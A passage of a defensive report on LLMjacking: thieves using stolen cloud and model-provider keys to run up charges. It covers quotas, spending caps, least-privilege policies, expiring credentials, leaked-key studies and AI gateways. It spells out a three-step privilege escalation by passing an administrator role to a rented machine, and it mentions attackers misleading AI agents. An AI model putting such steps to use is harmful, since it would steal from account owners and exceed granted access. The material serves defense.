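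Thieves who take over an account can use its existing quota or try to increase it, according to a July 2023 Microsoft report on cryptojacking in customers' Azure subscriptions. Some of those subscriptions had run up more than $300,000 in charges, and Microsoft advised customers to watch for unexpected quota increases. The report predates most LLMjacking, but the method would work for tokens too. AWS says that demand for Bedrock is so high that it gives priority to customers who are already using up their quota. This could put a thief who is using all of an account's quota ahead of an honest customer who requests an increase before needing it.

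AWS (2025) has since announced that its quota system can adjust limits automatically as a customer's use grows. The customer has to turn this on. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes one mode that only sends a message, at 80 and 95 per cent of the quota, and another that also requests an increase. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* suggests that customers consider automatic requests because a busy service starts to fail when it reaches its quota. But a thief's use can also trigger the increase.

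AWS can refuse these automatic requests, and the feature may not be reliable yet. cloudonaut's *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* describes a test in which it did not work correctly. For GPUs and tokens, the notification-only mode seems the better choice. An alert that an account has reached 80 per cent of a quota it normally barely uses is a useful warning of theft, and it does not depend on billing data.

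### How ceilings add up

Most quotas apply to one cloud account in one region, so a thief who reaches a limit can look for another region or account. Google Cloud says that use in one project does not affect the quota available in another, so a thief who can create projects may get a new allowance with each one. AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* explains that a company can have its organisation automatically request higher quotas for every new account. This saves the company's engineers time, but a thief who can create accounts could also benefit from the automatic requests.

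Low default quotas are the main protection, at least for chips. In an old post, the consultancy Cloudsoft lists a default of 128 virtual processors for AWS's P family, enough for one machine with eight GPUs. It recommends low limits as a precaution against cryptocurrency miners who take over an account. AWS's documentation for its Chinese regions now gives a default of zero for every GPU family. A thief who moves to a region the company has never used should be unable to get GPUs there without a quota increase.

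A quota of zero also inconveniences honest customers. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google Cloud user who wanted one GPU to train a speech model describes a global limit of zero and a form that accepted only values "between 0 and 0". The planned work would have cost between $35 and $140 a month.

Token quotas offer less protection in unused regions, because the published defaults for hosted models are in the millions of tokens. An account that has used Bedrock in only one region may be able to spend as much in several others. Blocking those regions with an organisation-wide rule is better than trying to lower every quota there.

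Thieves can also use services that the quota on rented machines does not cover. In 2023, Sysdig described a mining operation, which it named AMBERSQUID, that ran miners in less familiar AWS services and not only on rented machines. These services included one for building web applications and another, SageMaker, for training models. The operators therefore did not have to ask AWS for a higher machine quota. Sysdig estimated that the operation could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day.

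These services have quotas too. AWS Fundamentals counts 1,864 for SageMaker alone, and a customer can ask to raise 1,775 of them. Many apply to one type of machine doing one type of job, so the same machine can have separate quotas for training, Spot training and several other uses. An owner who has checked only the P family quotas therefore doesn't know how much the account can use in total.

Hosted models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, and AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* says that each has its own quotas, even for the same model. The burn-rate formula therefore has to include both endpoints' quotas. Customers can also buy Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages that service's limits itself, so they do not appear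 in AWS's quota system.

Few companies will work through thousands of quotas, and most do not need to. A company that never uses SageMaker or Claude Platform on AWS can block the whole service, then add up only the quotas for the services it uses. A ceiling on use is therefore much easier to set once permissions have blocked most of the services where a thief could spend money.

### Who may raise a quota

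A quota offers less protection when the rules on who can change it are loose, as they often are. On Google Cloud, the broad Owner and Editor roles include permission to change quotas, and Azure's Contributor role includes permission to request increases. Companies often give these roles to engineers, and sometimes to programs, for work unrelated to quotas. A thief who steals one of their credentials can then request a higher quota.

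AWS has a separate permission for requesting a quota increase, `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`. A company can reserve it for one or two people and give everyone else AWS's read-only policy for quotas. It should also restrict who can turn on automatic adjustment and who can open support cases. Customers request increases for the second Bedrock endpoint through a support form, so blocking the quota permission alone would not prevent those requests.

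A determined thief may be able to remove restrictions set inside a single account, as the intruder who gained administrator rights in eight minutes could have done. An organisation-wide rule is stronger, because an administrator of a member account cannot override it. The company can use such a rule to make every quota increase go through a central team, though this delays researchers somewhat. The security team can then reasonably treat a request from anyone else as a sign of a stolen credential, even if the provider refuses it.

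## Stopping service at a set sum: spending caps

A spending cap limits the total a thief can spend, usually per month, while a quota limits how fast they can spend it. The non-profit in the three-week theft lost about $20 a minute. At that rate, the thief would have reached a $5,000 cap in about four hours, and the non-profit would have avoided most of the $600,000 loss.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that providers should apply such caps by default. Coding agents have made it easy to start software that calls paid services, and a warning email can't stop the charges while the customer is asleep. Willison would let customers remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box that accepts responsibility for later charges. His argument is about runaway software, but it applies at least as well to theft.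 Some of the victims Mandiant found had never switched on hosted models and so would not have thought to cap them, which means only a default cap could have helped.

### Errors or a bill

The usual objection to spending caps is that a provider should not switch off a customer's live service over money. Willison answers that most businesses would probably prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but this is a guess, and the preference must depend on the business. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, describes a cap as a choice between two failures, a stopped service and a growing bill. A cap should stop a prototype but probably not an online shop on its busiest day.

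The website host Vercel has sided with Willison, citing customer feedback in its announcement, *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*. Cloudflare, which also runs customers' websites and programs, leaves the choice to the customer. Dubey (2026), in *Spend Limits on a Cloudflare Workers Fleet*, plans to use alerts for a small group of sites, plus one high cap to stop runaway spending.

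The shop can tick the opt-out box, which removes much of the objection. A business that never noticed the setting could still first learn of it when its service stops. A default cap well above normal spending would make that rare and still prevent the largest losses.

### What AWS offers

AWS announced spend limits on 16 September 2026. The customer sets a maximum monthly charge, before tax, for a "project", which AWS defines here as one AWS account plus settings for sharing it. If charges reach the limit, AWS stops everything in the project, including rented machines. It sends warnings when charges reach 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the limit, and when the project looks likely to reach it within 10 days. The owner can restart the project by raising the limit. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

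The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS sets this minimum so that ordinary variation in spending doesn't shut projects down. But the estimate takes into account the previous month's activity, so a large theft in October could raise the lowest limit available in November.

Customers can also choose controls that start earlier. AWS can block new launches about seven days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, pause idle machines at five days, and stop whatever costs most at four. The last option is dangerous for machine-learning teams, whose biggest cost may well be a training run. AWS saves copies of the machine's attached disks and then terminates it, so the run loses anything not written to those disks. If the biggest cost is reserved capacity for a customised model, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's weights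 (the numbers that training produced), and the customer has to train the model again. These controls would also do little against a thief who spends $1 million in eight hours, because they depend on a forecast made days ahead.

So far AWS has released spend limits to only some customers. Each customer can apply them to at most 10 projects, and the new scheme does not include every AWS service. AWS designed the limits for experiments and learning, and suggests them for production only where a brief pause is acceptable. These restrictions explain why Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published on 4 December, still said that AWS offered no hard limit.

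Three days earlier, AWS had launched a more useful control for hosted models. According to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* (2026), a company can now set a daily, weekly or monthly "AI budget" from its management account and have AWS block Bedrock for a whole member account. The block begins within minutes of reaching the limit, and the customer pays for any use in the meantime. A daily budget works particularly well against theft, because a thief can use only one day's allowance before the block. These budgets count only model use priced by the token, so they miss reserved capacity. Budgets for a single user or group send alerts but don't block use.

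何 (2026) reports in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* that Amazon Bedrock Gateway sets dollar caps for particular users or departments and blocks their calls once they reach the cap. As with any gateway, the cap would be of little use if a stolen credential could also call Bedrock directly.

### What Google Cloud offers

Google Cloud previewed its spend caps in July 2026 and released them to all its direct customers in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Companies that buy through a reseller cannot use them. Each cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services:

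- the Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, where companies use hosted models and train their own
- Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers
- Cloud Run functions, which runs short pieces of code on demand

Google's list of four services that support spend caps is complete. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) counts six because it adds two products from Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. According to Firebase, caps on its products act on the underlying Gemini, Agent Platform and Cloud Run services.

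Reports also disagree about what happens at the end of the month. Heaton wrote in October that a block lasts until somebody lifts it. That was true of the preview, as Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* (2026) confirm, but Google now lifts the block automatically at the start of the next month. This restores the theft victim's service, but it also lets a thief whose key still works spend up to the cap again.

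The caps do not cover Compute Engine, Google's machine-rental service, so rented machines, including those with GPUs or TPUs, keep costing money while they run, even after a cap takes effect. A thief mining cryptocurrency on them could go on adding charges after every cap in the project had been reached. A cap on Agent Platform should block new training jobs there, but Google lets requests already in progress finish, so a job that a thief had started might continue.

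Google enforces the caps using estimates at list price, which it can calculate faster than a final bill. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. The customer pays for any use during the delay, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Google AI Studio, a website for developers who use Gemini, has its own project caps with a delay of about 10 minutes, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. The customer also pays for any overrun during that delay.

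A company with 50 projects would need 100 caps to cover the Gemini API and Agent Platform in each. It can create them with a script, but someone has to remember to cap each new project, and a thief who can create projects may get one with no cap. Caps on the victims' projects would not have helped either in the October 2026 case where attackers linked their own projects to victims' billing.

### Azure, OpenAI and Anthropic

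Microsoft added caps for hosted models in November 2026, as a preview in Foundry, Azure's service for building with AI models. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) describes a policy that tracks spending or tokens as requests run and can send an alert or block new requests. The policy can apply to a project, a copy of a model or a single agent. It does not cover ordinary GPU machines elsewhere in the subscription.

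OpenAI lets a customer set a monthly limit for the organisation or for one project, but the limit stops requests only if the customer also turns on a separate enforcement setting. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) warns that customers often mistake the alert for a cap that stops requests. Anthropic has a limit for the organisation and separate limits for its workspaces, and a workspace without its own limit gets the organisation's. A limit set with Anthropic would not normally protect a company that buys Claude through Bedrock, because AWS handles that billing.

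Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) reports that neither company, nor Google, offers a separate rate limit for each key, so it recommends a separate project or workspace for each client or website. OpenAI also sets its own monthly ceiling for each customer, $500 at the entry level, which limits a new customer's loss even if nobody has changed the settings.

Prepaid credit is an older and simpler cap. The customer buys, say, $200 of credit and turns off automatic top-up, and the service stops when the credit runs out. Heaton recommends prepaid credit where a provider has no cap of its own. If automatic top-up is left on, a thief can keep spending as long as the payment card works.

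### Home-made caps

Before providers offered caps, customers built them from budget alerts. Google Cloud could send each alert to a person and to a program that could act on it. eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs* describes this as a way to limit spending by students and researchers, or to stop some machines without affecting storage.

A common but much cruder version was a script that disconnected the whole project from its billing account. Aleinikov points out that this stopped everything in the project, including databases, storage and the DNS records that tell browsers where to find a website. Customers could also lose data, because a provider may delete what nobody is paying to store. The script also relied on billing data that could be hours old.

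On AWS, a budget can trigger a policy that denies further requests. In *How to add a total monthly spend limit in 2023*, a contributor to AWS's support forum warns that this can prevent a busy production service from adding the machines it needs. Convective combines automatic denials with early alerts, separate accounts, blocked regions and rules for shutting down temporary machines. The shutdown rules are essential because denying new requests does not stop machines already running.

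Such scripts are still worth having for rented GPUs, especially on Google Cloud, where the official caps do not cover them. A script that only shuts down GPU machines is much safer than one that disconnects billing. A delay also does less damage with rented GPUs than with model access. The 20 mining machines in the earlier example cost $800 an hour, so an eight-hour delay would cost $6,400. The same delay would have allowed almost all of the $1 million theft of model access.

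### What a delay adds to the bill

The most that a thief can cost a company with a spending cap is roughly:

cap + (burn rate × delay before the cap takes effect)

The delay matters far more in a fast theft. This table gives the extra charges for three burn rates:

| Delay | $20 a minute (the non-profit) | $30 a minute (a quota limit) | $2,000 a minute (the $1 million theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $200 | $300 | $20,000 |
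| 1 hour | $1,200 | $1,800 | $120,000 |
| 8 hours | $9,600 | $14,400 | $960,000 |

The eight-hour row is realistic for a home-made cap on AWS, because AWS updates its ordinary budget data at most three times a day, according to Convective. With a 10-minute delay, a $5,000 cap would have limited the $1 million theft to about $25,000, five times the cap. Adding a quota that limited spending to $30 a minute would have reduced the loss to $5,300. The quota alone would still have allowed $43,200 a day.

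AWS may not charge for use beyond a project's spend limit. It describes the limit as the most a customer will pay, and refers to uncharged use beyond it. But to restart the project in the same month, the customer has to set a new limit that also covers the uncharged use. If a thief used up a project's $500 limit and then another $20,000 of services before AWS stopped the project, the owner would need a new limit of at least $20,500. AWS's documentation leaves open whether the owner would then have to pay the $20,000.

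### A thief who can lift the cap

A cap offers little protection against someone who can change it. An AWS project owner can raise the spend limit at any time, and AWS then restarts the project if it had paused it. The owner can also remove the limit, after which AWS stops monitoring the project's costs.

Google lets billing administrators and project Owners manage caps, according to G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) ("Preventing unintended charges with spend cap budgets"). A lifted cap does not take effect again that month unless someone raises its amount, so a thief with the Owner role needs to lift it only once. Moving the project to a different billing account also deletes its caps, and restores service if a cap had stopped it.

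This weakness matters less in ordinary LLMjacking, where the thief typically holds a key that can call a model and do little else. AWS's AI budgets are also harder to tamper with, since the company sets them from the management account. An intruder who becomes administrator of a member account should not be able to change them.

### A thief who spends up to the cap

At $2,000 a minute, a thief would reach a $5,000 cap in two and a half minutes. The company's own software would then start to fail along with the thief's. A thief who uses up a per-minute quota also causes failures, but those end soon after the thief stops. An outage caused by a monthly cap can last until the next month unless somebody intervenes. Someone who wants to harm the company rather than resell its tokens could cause such an outage deliberately.

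Software may not handle the refusal well. OpenAI returns error 429 when a project reaches its cap, and programs often respond to that code by waiting and retrying. Anthropic returns error 400, with a message saying when access will resume. Digital Matters notes that retrying will not help in either case, and advises customers to test how their software behaves at a cap.

The owner should cancel the stolen credential before restoring service, or the thief can resume using the account. On Google Cloud, the owner should then lift the cap and increase its amount, so that it can take effect again that month. Google says services may take up to an hour to recover fully.

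An outage can spread beyond the work that caused it. Dubey describes five websites that shared one Cloudflare account and began returning errors for images in early October 2026. Without any theft, the sites had together used up the account's free allowance for resizing images, which Cloudflare's new spending caps do not cover. At Vercel, a cap covers a whole team, so reaching it pauses every live site the team runs, and visitors see an error. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, the team then has to restart each site separately, even after raising the cap. A cap on Google's Agent Platform can also stop a company's AI coding tools, because Google Cloud counts both towards the same project limit.

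### Keeping experiments apart

Heaton's remedy is to give experiments their own account or project. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on experiments and $20,000 on a customer-facing service that uses the same models. If both run in one project with a $25,000 cap, a thief who steals a researcher's key can spend thousands of dollars before reaching the cap, which then shuts down the customer-facing service too. With separate projects, the company can cap the experiments at $1,500. A theft there would cost a few hundred dollars plus the overrun, and would interrupt only the research.

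The production project still needs protection, because its keys can leak too. A company might cap it at $60,000, three times its normal monthly spending, so that only a serious theft or fault would stop service. The company could still lose a lot of money, so the project also needs a quota to slow the spending and an alert that reaches somebody at night. Separating the projects also works only if each credential is confined to its own project. If the researcher's key also works in the production project, a thief can avoid the $1,500 cap by spending there.

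## Limiting what each credential can do: least-privilege access

Keeping a researcher's key out of the production project is a small example of least privilege, the rule that each principal should have only the permissions its task requires. This rule is the main defense in the second view. A stolen credential is of little use to a thief who wants computing power unless it can start machines, call a model, or create another credential that can do either. Quotas, caps and alerts all allow some spending, but a missing permission blocks the first request.

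Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces a FortiGuard Labs case that shows how much a thief can gain from excess permissions. The thief used a leaked, long-lived AWS key with administrator rights to create a new user, subscribe that user to AI models through AWS Marketplace (where AWS sells other companies' products) and begin calling them. A key that could only read files from one storage folder would not have allowed any of these steps.

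### How AWS evaluates a request

Each request names an action and a resource, such as "run a model" and the model in question. AWS also identifies the principal that sent the request, the address it came from and the region it was sent to. A permission policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under stated conditions. AWS checks the policies that apply to the principal and refuses the request by default. If any statement that matches the request is a "deny", AWS refuses it. Otherwise AWS looks for a matching "allow", and within one account a single match is usually enough. The order and precision of the statements don't matter, so a broad "deny" overrides a narrow "allow". Google Cloud also refuses requests by default and checks its deny rules first. Azure adds up the permissions in all of a principal's roles, and customers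 can rarely write their own deny rules there, so removing a permission usually means removing the role that grants it.

### A policy for an application that calls one model

Suppose a customer-service program uses one model in AWS's main US region. Its policy could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CallOneModel",
      "Effect": "Allow",
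      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoNewKeysOrServices",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:*", "aws-marketplace:*", "servicequotas:*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows one action on one model in one region. The second denies every action in the services that create users and keys, subscribe to models and raise quotas. An administrator therefore has to enable the model before the program first uses it.

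The second statement may look redundant, since AWS refuses whatever no policy allows. It matters when someone later adds a broader policy, perhaps to fix an error in a hurry:

| Request | With this policy alone | If someone also attaches administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Call the named model in the named region | Allowed | Allowed |
| Call the same model in another region | Refused by default | Allowed |
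| Start a GPU machine | Refused by default | Allowed |
| Create an access key | Refused by the "deny" | Still refused |

AWS publishes a sample policy that denies calls to one named model. It suits a company that wants to keep staff from using a particular expensive model, but it is weak protection against theft because a thief whose credential has broad Bedrock access can use any other model.

Naming the permitted model in the policy also limits how fast a thief can spend money. At the default quotas in the main US region, a thief could spend $15 a minute on uncached tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another $150 a minute on those from Claude Opus 4.7. A policy that allows only Sonnet cuts this maximum from $165 a minute for both models to $15. That is still $21,600 a day, and no permission policy can set a limit in tokens or dollars.

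Naming the region in a policy can be harder for many newer models, because AWS spreads their requests over several regions through what it calls an inference profile. The policy then has to allow both the profile and the model in every region the profile uses. A company can add a condition that lets the program reach the model only through that profile, so that a thief can't call the model in each region directly.

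Azure has a ready-made role that lets a program call OpenAI models but not create new deployments of them. Google Cloud's standard user role for Agent Platform permits training jobs as well as model calls, so a company that wants to allow only model calls needs to write a custom role.

### A policy for a training job

Training takes more permissions, because someone has to start a machine and the machine needs its own access to the data. This policy is for the person or program that launches the job:

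```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ApprovedMachineTypes",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["p5.48xlarge", "g6.xlarge"]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "PartsOfTheMachine",
      "Effect": "Allow",
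      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1::image/ami-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:subnet/subnet-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:security-group/sg-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:network-interface/*",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:volume/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "PassOneRole",
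      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/training-job",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:PassedToService": "ec2.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows two machine types, a large one with eight GPUs and a small one for tests. AWS also checks permission for the other resources a launch involves, such as the disk image and the network, and the second statement lists those. An engineer might shorten that list to an asterisk, meaning "any resource". The second statement would then also allow machines of any type, so the limit in the first statement would have no effect.

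This policy doesn't limit the number of machines. Under the earlier example's quota of 384 virtual processors, a thief could run two of the large machines, at an assumed $80 an hour. A working policy would also let the launcher view and shut down its own machines.

### Why passing a role is dangerous

A rented machine acts under a role, and whoever launches the machine chooses the role. AWS calls this "passing" the role and requires a separate permission for it. Suppose that the third statement allowed the launcher to pass any role, and that the account had an administrator role meant for a deployment server. A thief with the launcher's credential could then:

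1. start the small approved machine and pass it the administrator role;
2. include a startup script that collects the role's temporary credentials from the machine's internal address and sends them out;
3. use those credentials to create users, enable models and start machines of any type.

The small machine would add very little to the owner's bill, but the thief would have turned a credential that could start only two types of machine into an administrator's. With the policy as written, the thief can pass only the `training-job` role. If that role can only read one set of training data and save results to one folder, the thief gains only those permissions.

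Google Cloud has a similar permission to "act as" a service account, and Azure has one for assigning an identity to a machine. A thief may not need to pass a role if the stolen credential can edit the code of a program that already runs under a powerful one. A company should therefore guard the right to change such a program's code as carefully as it guards the program's role.

### Credentials that expire

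An expiry date limits how long a stolen credential is useful. Without one, a key can keep working long after people have forgotten it. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* gives creation dates for 2,903 leaked keys that still worked in August 2026. The median key was about five years old (1,831 days), and the oldest was 17.4 years old. Only 25 had been created in the previous 30 days. In 86% of cases the owner had no newer key, which suggests that nobody had tried to replace the leaked one. The sample exaggerates this neglect because it includes only working keys, which leaves out any that owners had replaced and deleted.

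A thief with a temporary credential can directly spend at most the burn rate multiplied by the time left before it expires. For a one-hour credential, that is $900 at $15 a minute and $120,000 at $2,000 a minute, the rate in the $1 million theft, so expiry alone is poor protection against a fast thief. Expiry also fails if the thief has broken into the machine and can keep collecting new credentials, or uses the hour to create a permanent user. The policies above block the creation of users, which is one reason to combine expiry with narrow permissions.

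Programs on AWS's own machines get temporary credentials automatically, but a program running elsewhere has traditionally needed a stored key. Workload identity federation removes that need: the program proves where it runs and gets a short-lived credential in return. Take a job on GitHub, a site where developers store and test code, that has to start a training run on AWS:

1. The company tells AWS to trust identity statements signed by GitHub, and writes a rule naming the code repository and branch that may use a certain role.
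2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the repository and branch and expires within minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to AWS, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the company's rule.
4. If they match, AWS issues a temporary credential for the role.

The company has no permanent key to leak, but it has to write the rule carefully. If the rule accepts jobs from any GitHub repository, a stranger's job can use the role. Anyone who can change the code on the approved branch can also use the role, so the company has to protect that branch as carefully as it would have protected the key.

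Many AI tools still depend on permanent keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to outside tools and data. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or similar long-lived secrets. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way for a program to get limited access through a user's login. The paper also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The same survey counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds in 2025. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the secrets detected in a similar count for 2024 did not necessarily work and may not have been exploited.

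### Keys made only for models

Bedrock's own API keys are also either long-term or short-term. A long-term key belongs to an AWS user and can last for years or have no expiry date. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and has no more permissions than the principal that generated it. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out the service. A company can forbid long-term keys or set a maximum lifetime for new ones.

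Thieves also have a reason to create long-term Bedrock keys, which still work if the owner cancels only the leaked access key. According to the FortiGuard Labs analysis, intruders in such thefts typically generate a Bedrock key for the new user. The "deny" in the first policy above covers the creation of long-term Bedrock keys, because AWS handles their creation in the same service as users and access keys.

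Keys for AI services now leak in large numbers, often in container images, the packaged copies of software that developers publish for others to run. The security company Flare scanned Docker Hub, the best-known public library of images, for a month and found secrets in more than 10,000 images (*Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*). Keys to AI models were the most common kind, at almost 4,000. Developers often deleted the secret from the image, but 75% did not cancel or replace the key. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) confirmed 199 working credentials on Docker Hub, of which 81 were for AI services and only five were AWS access keys. AWS credentials made up a larger share on websites, at more than 16% of the 1,748 exposed credentials verified in *Keys on Doormats* (2026).

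### The Stony Brook experiment

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested what thieves do with keys in container images. Over four months, they published 300 decoy images on eight public libraries without advertising them (Markovic, 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*). Each image was a copy of a common web server with AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys inside.

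The researchers published the first 100 images on Docker Hub. The first AWS key was used 7.86 seconds after publication, the median was 51 seconds, and thieves had tried every AWS key within 15 minutes. The researchers concluded that publishing a key is, for practical purposes, the same as having it compromised. Docker Hub's download counter runs five or six minutes behind, so an owner watching it would usually have learned of the first download too late.

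The thieves almost never ran the software. Their bots probably monitored Docker Hub's list of new images, used each image's build history to pick layers likely to hold credentials, and downloaded only those. During the experiment, the AWS keys received more than 140,000 requests from over 5,000 addresses. Almost every bot first tested its key by requesting the owner's identity from AWS, and about half the addresses went no further. AWS answers that request for any working key, whatever its permissions, so least privilege cannot prevent or slow this test.

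The thieves treated the model keys differently. They tested the OpenAI keys in small bursts, then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. Those requests averaged about 126,000 tokens each, similar to the length that the average cost suggests for requests in the $1 million theft. The researchers suspect that thieves resold the keys and that buyers used them later. An owner who had replaced the OpenAI keys during those weeks would have prevented most of the loss. Owners of the Claude keys had less time, because thieves drained those keys in a single day, after an update to the images on day eight.

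In the second round, which used 200 images, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Thieves never used a restricted key for a call that consumed tokens, and the researchers infer that the bots can tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones.

How strongly the evidence supports that inference depends on how many keys were in each group, and Markovic says only that "some" were restricted. If half were restricted and thieves chose keys at random, there would be an even chance that a single drained key was unrestricted, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance that ten drained keys all were. The OpenAI theft that Markovic describes in detail involved a single key. It also emptied the account, so thieves could not have drained any other keys that drew on the same balance, whatever their permissions.

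Removing model access from a key prevents thieves from using it to run up model charges, but also makes it useless to an application that needs a model. The experiment is good evidence for removing model access from keys that don't need it. It did not test whether thieves would ignore a key that can call only one cheap model.

### Gateways that hold everyone's keys

An AI gateway such as LiteLLM stores a company's model-provider keys and issues a separate key to each application, so the provider keys stay out of the applications. A thief who steals an application's key can use it only through the gateway, where the company can restrict it to one model or a daily spending limit, and can cancel it without affecting other applications. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer separate limits on each key, so the gateway fills that gap.

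Gateways also help secure AI agents. *Agent Authenticator* identifies four weaknesses in how agents use credentials. Other programs on the same machine can read an agent's keys and use them from anywhere. Safeguards that run inside the agent can fail when an attacker misleads it. The keys permit far more than the task requires and last far too long. Services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. A gateway that runs on another machine and checks each request itself keeps the real keys and the safeguards out of the agent's reach. It can also give each agent its own key with narrow permissions.

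However, a thief who gets into the gateway may get every key at once, so criminals' AI agents look for gateways that companies have left open to the internet. Programs that hold keys for others can also have flaws. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes one in Docker Sandboxes, a tool that runs AI coding agents in isolation and adds developers' keys to outgoing requests. When a developer approved an add-on, the tool recorded which web addresses could receive the key, but it did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update could therefore redirect the key to an attacker's server, and the logs would not show that the tool had sent it. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

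A company can reduce this risk by keeping the gateway off the public internet and giving it provider keys with only the permissions it needs. If the models run on Bedrock, the gateway can use a role with temporary credentials instead of storing an AWS key. Giving the gateway a single role that can call every model in every region is convenient, but it creates the kind of broad credential that least privilege is meant to prevent.

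### How much leaked keys can do

Many leaked AWS keys have far more permissions than any single task needs. Truffle Security found that 10,625 of the 64,024 keys it examined, or about one in six, belonged to an account's root user, the identity created when the account was opened. This user is unrelated to the root of an organisation. Permission policies inside the account cannot restrict it. Of the root keys that still worked, 130 belonged to organisations' management accounts.

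The share of ordinary users' keys with administrator rights is less certain. Truffle Security could read the policies of 1,157 users whose keys still worked, and 976 of them, or 84%, had full administrator rights. But a key needs some administrative permission to read its own user's policies, so this sample favours powerful keys, as the company acknowledges. The true share must lie between 13%, if none of the other 6,433 users were administrators, and nearly 100%, and even 13% is high for keys that strangers can find.

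Most of these accounts looked nearly abandoned, with median spending of three cents in July 2026. But a thief who has a key with administrator rights can enable models on an idle account as easily as on a busy one.

### Trimming permissions from past use

AWS's Access Analyzer compares what a key's attached policies allow with what its owner has done with it. AWS suggests using the tool regularly to find principals with excessive permissions and to see which actions they perform. It can also draft a policy from up to 90 days of the activity log, which is much quicker than writing one by hand. Google Cloud has a similar tool that recommends roles with fewer permissions.

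These tools are best at finding permissions that nobody uses. In the September 2025 theft, the web server had a Bedrock permission it didn't need. A review of past use should have flagged that permission, and the company could have removed it without disrupting its work.

A policy drafted from a 90-day log of past use will break a yearly job that didn't run in that period. If an intruder was active during those 90 days, the draft may also allow whatever the intruder did. The log has no separate entry for passing a role, and AWS leaves that permission out of the policies it drafts. A training job that relies on such a policy will fail at the first launch, and an engineer in a hurry may fix it by allowing the launcher to pass every role.

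No tool of this kind can remove a permission that an application uses every day, even if it is the one a thief wants.

### When the owner needs what the thief wants

The most serious objection to relying on least privilege is that some legitimate work needs broad access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost about $600,000 in three weeks, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Its testing requires keys that can call models, often heavily and probably across many models. A policy that allowed only one model would have stopped that work.

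A company can still restrict where requests come from. If an application always reaches Bedrock through the company's private network, a condition in its policy can require that route. A stolen key then fails on the thief's own computer, even though the key has permission to call the model. In the September 2025 case, such a condition would probably have made the stolen temporary credentials useless outside the victim's network. It would not have stopped the intruder Darktrace found on a gateway machine, because requests from that machine would have taken the approved route. Staff who work from home would also have to connect through the company's network before calling the model.

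When many people must use a key from many places, its permissions can do little more than block unneeded models and prevent the creation of new credentials. The company then has to rely mainly on quotas and caps to limit the loss. Least-privilege access is therefore more effective for the many credentials that have no reason to reach a model or a GPU than for the few that do.

### Research that changes every week

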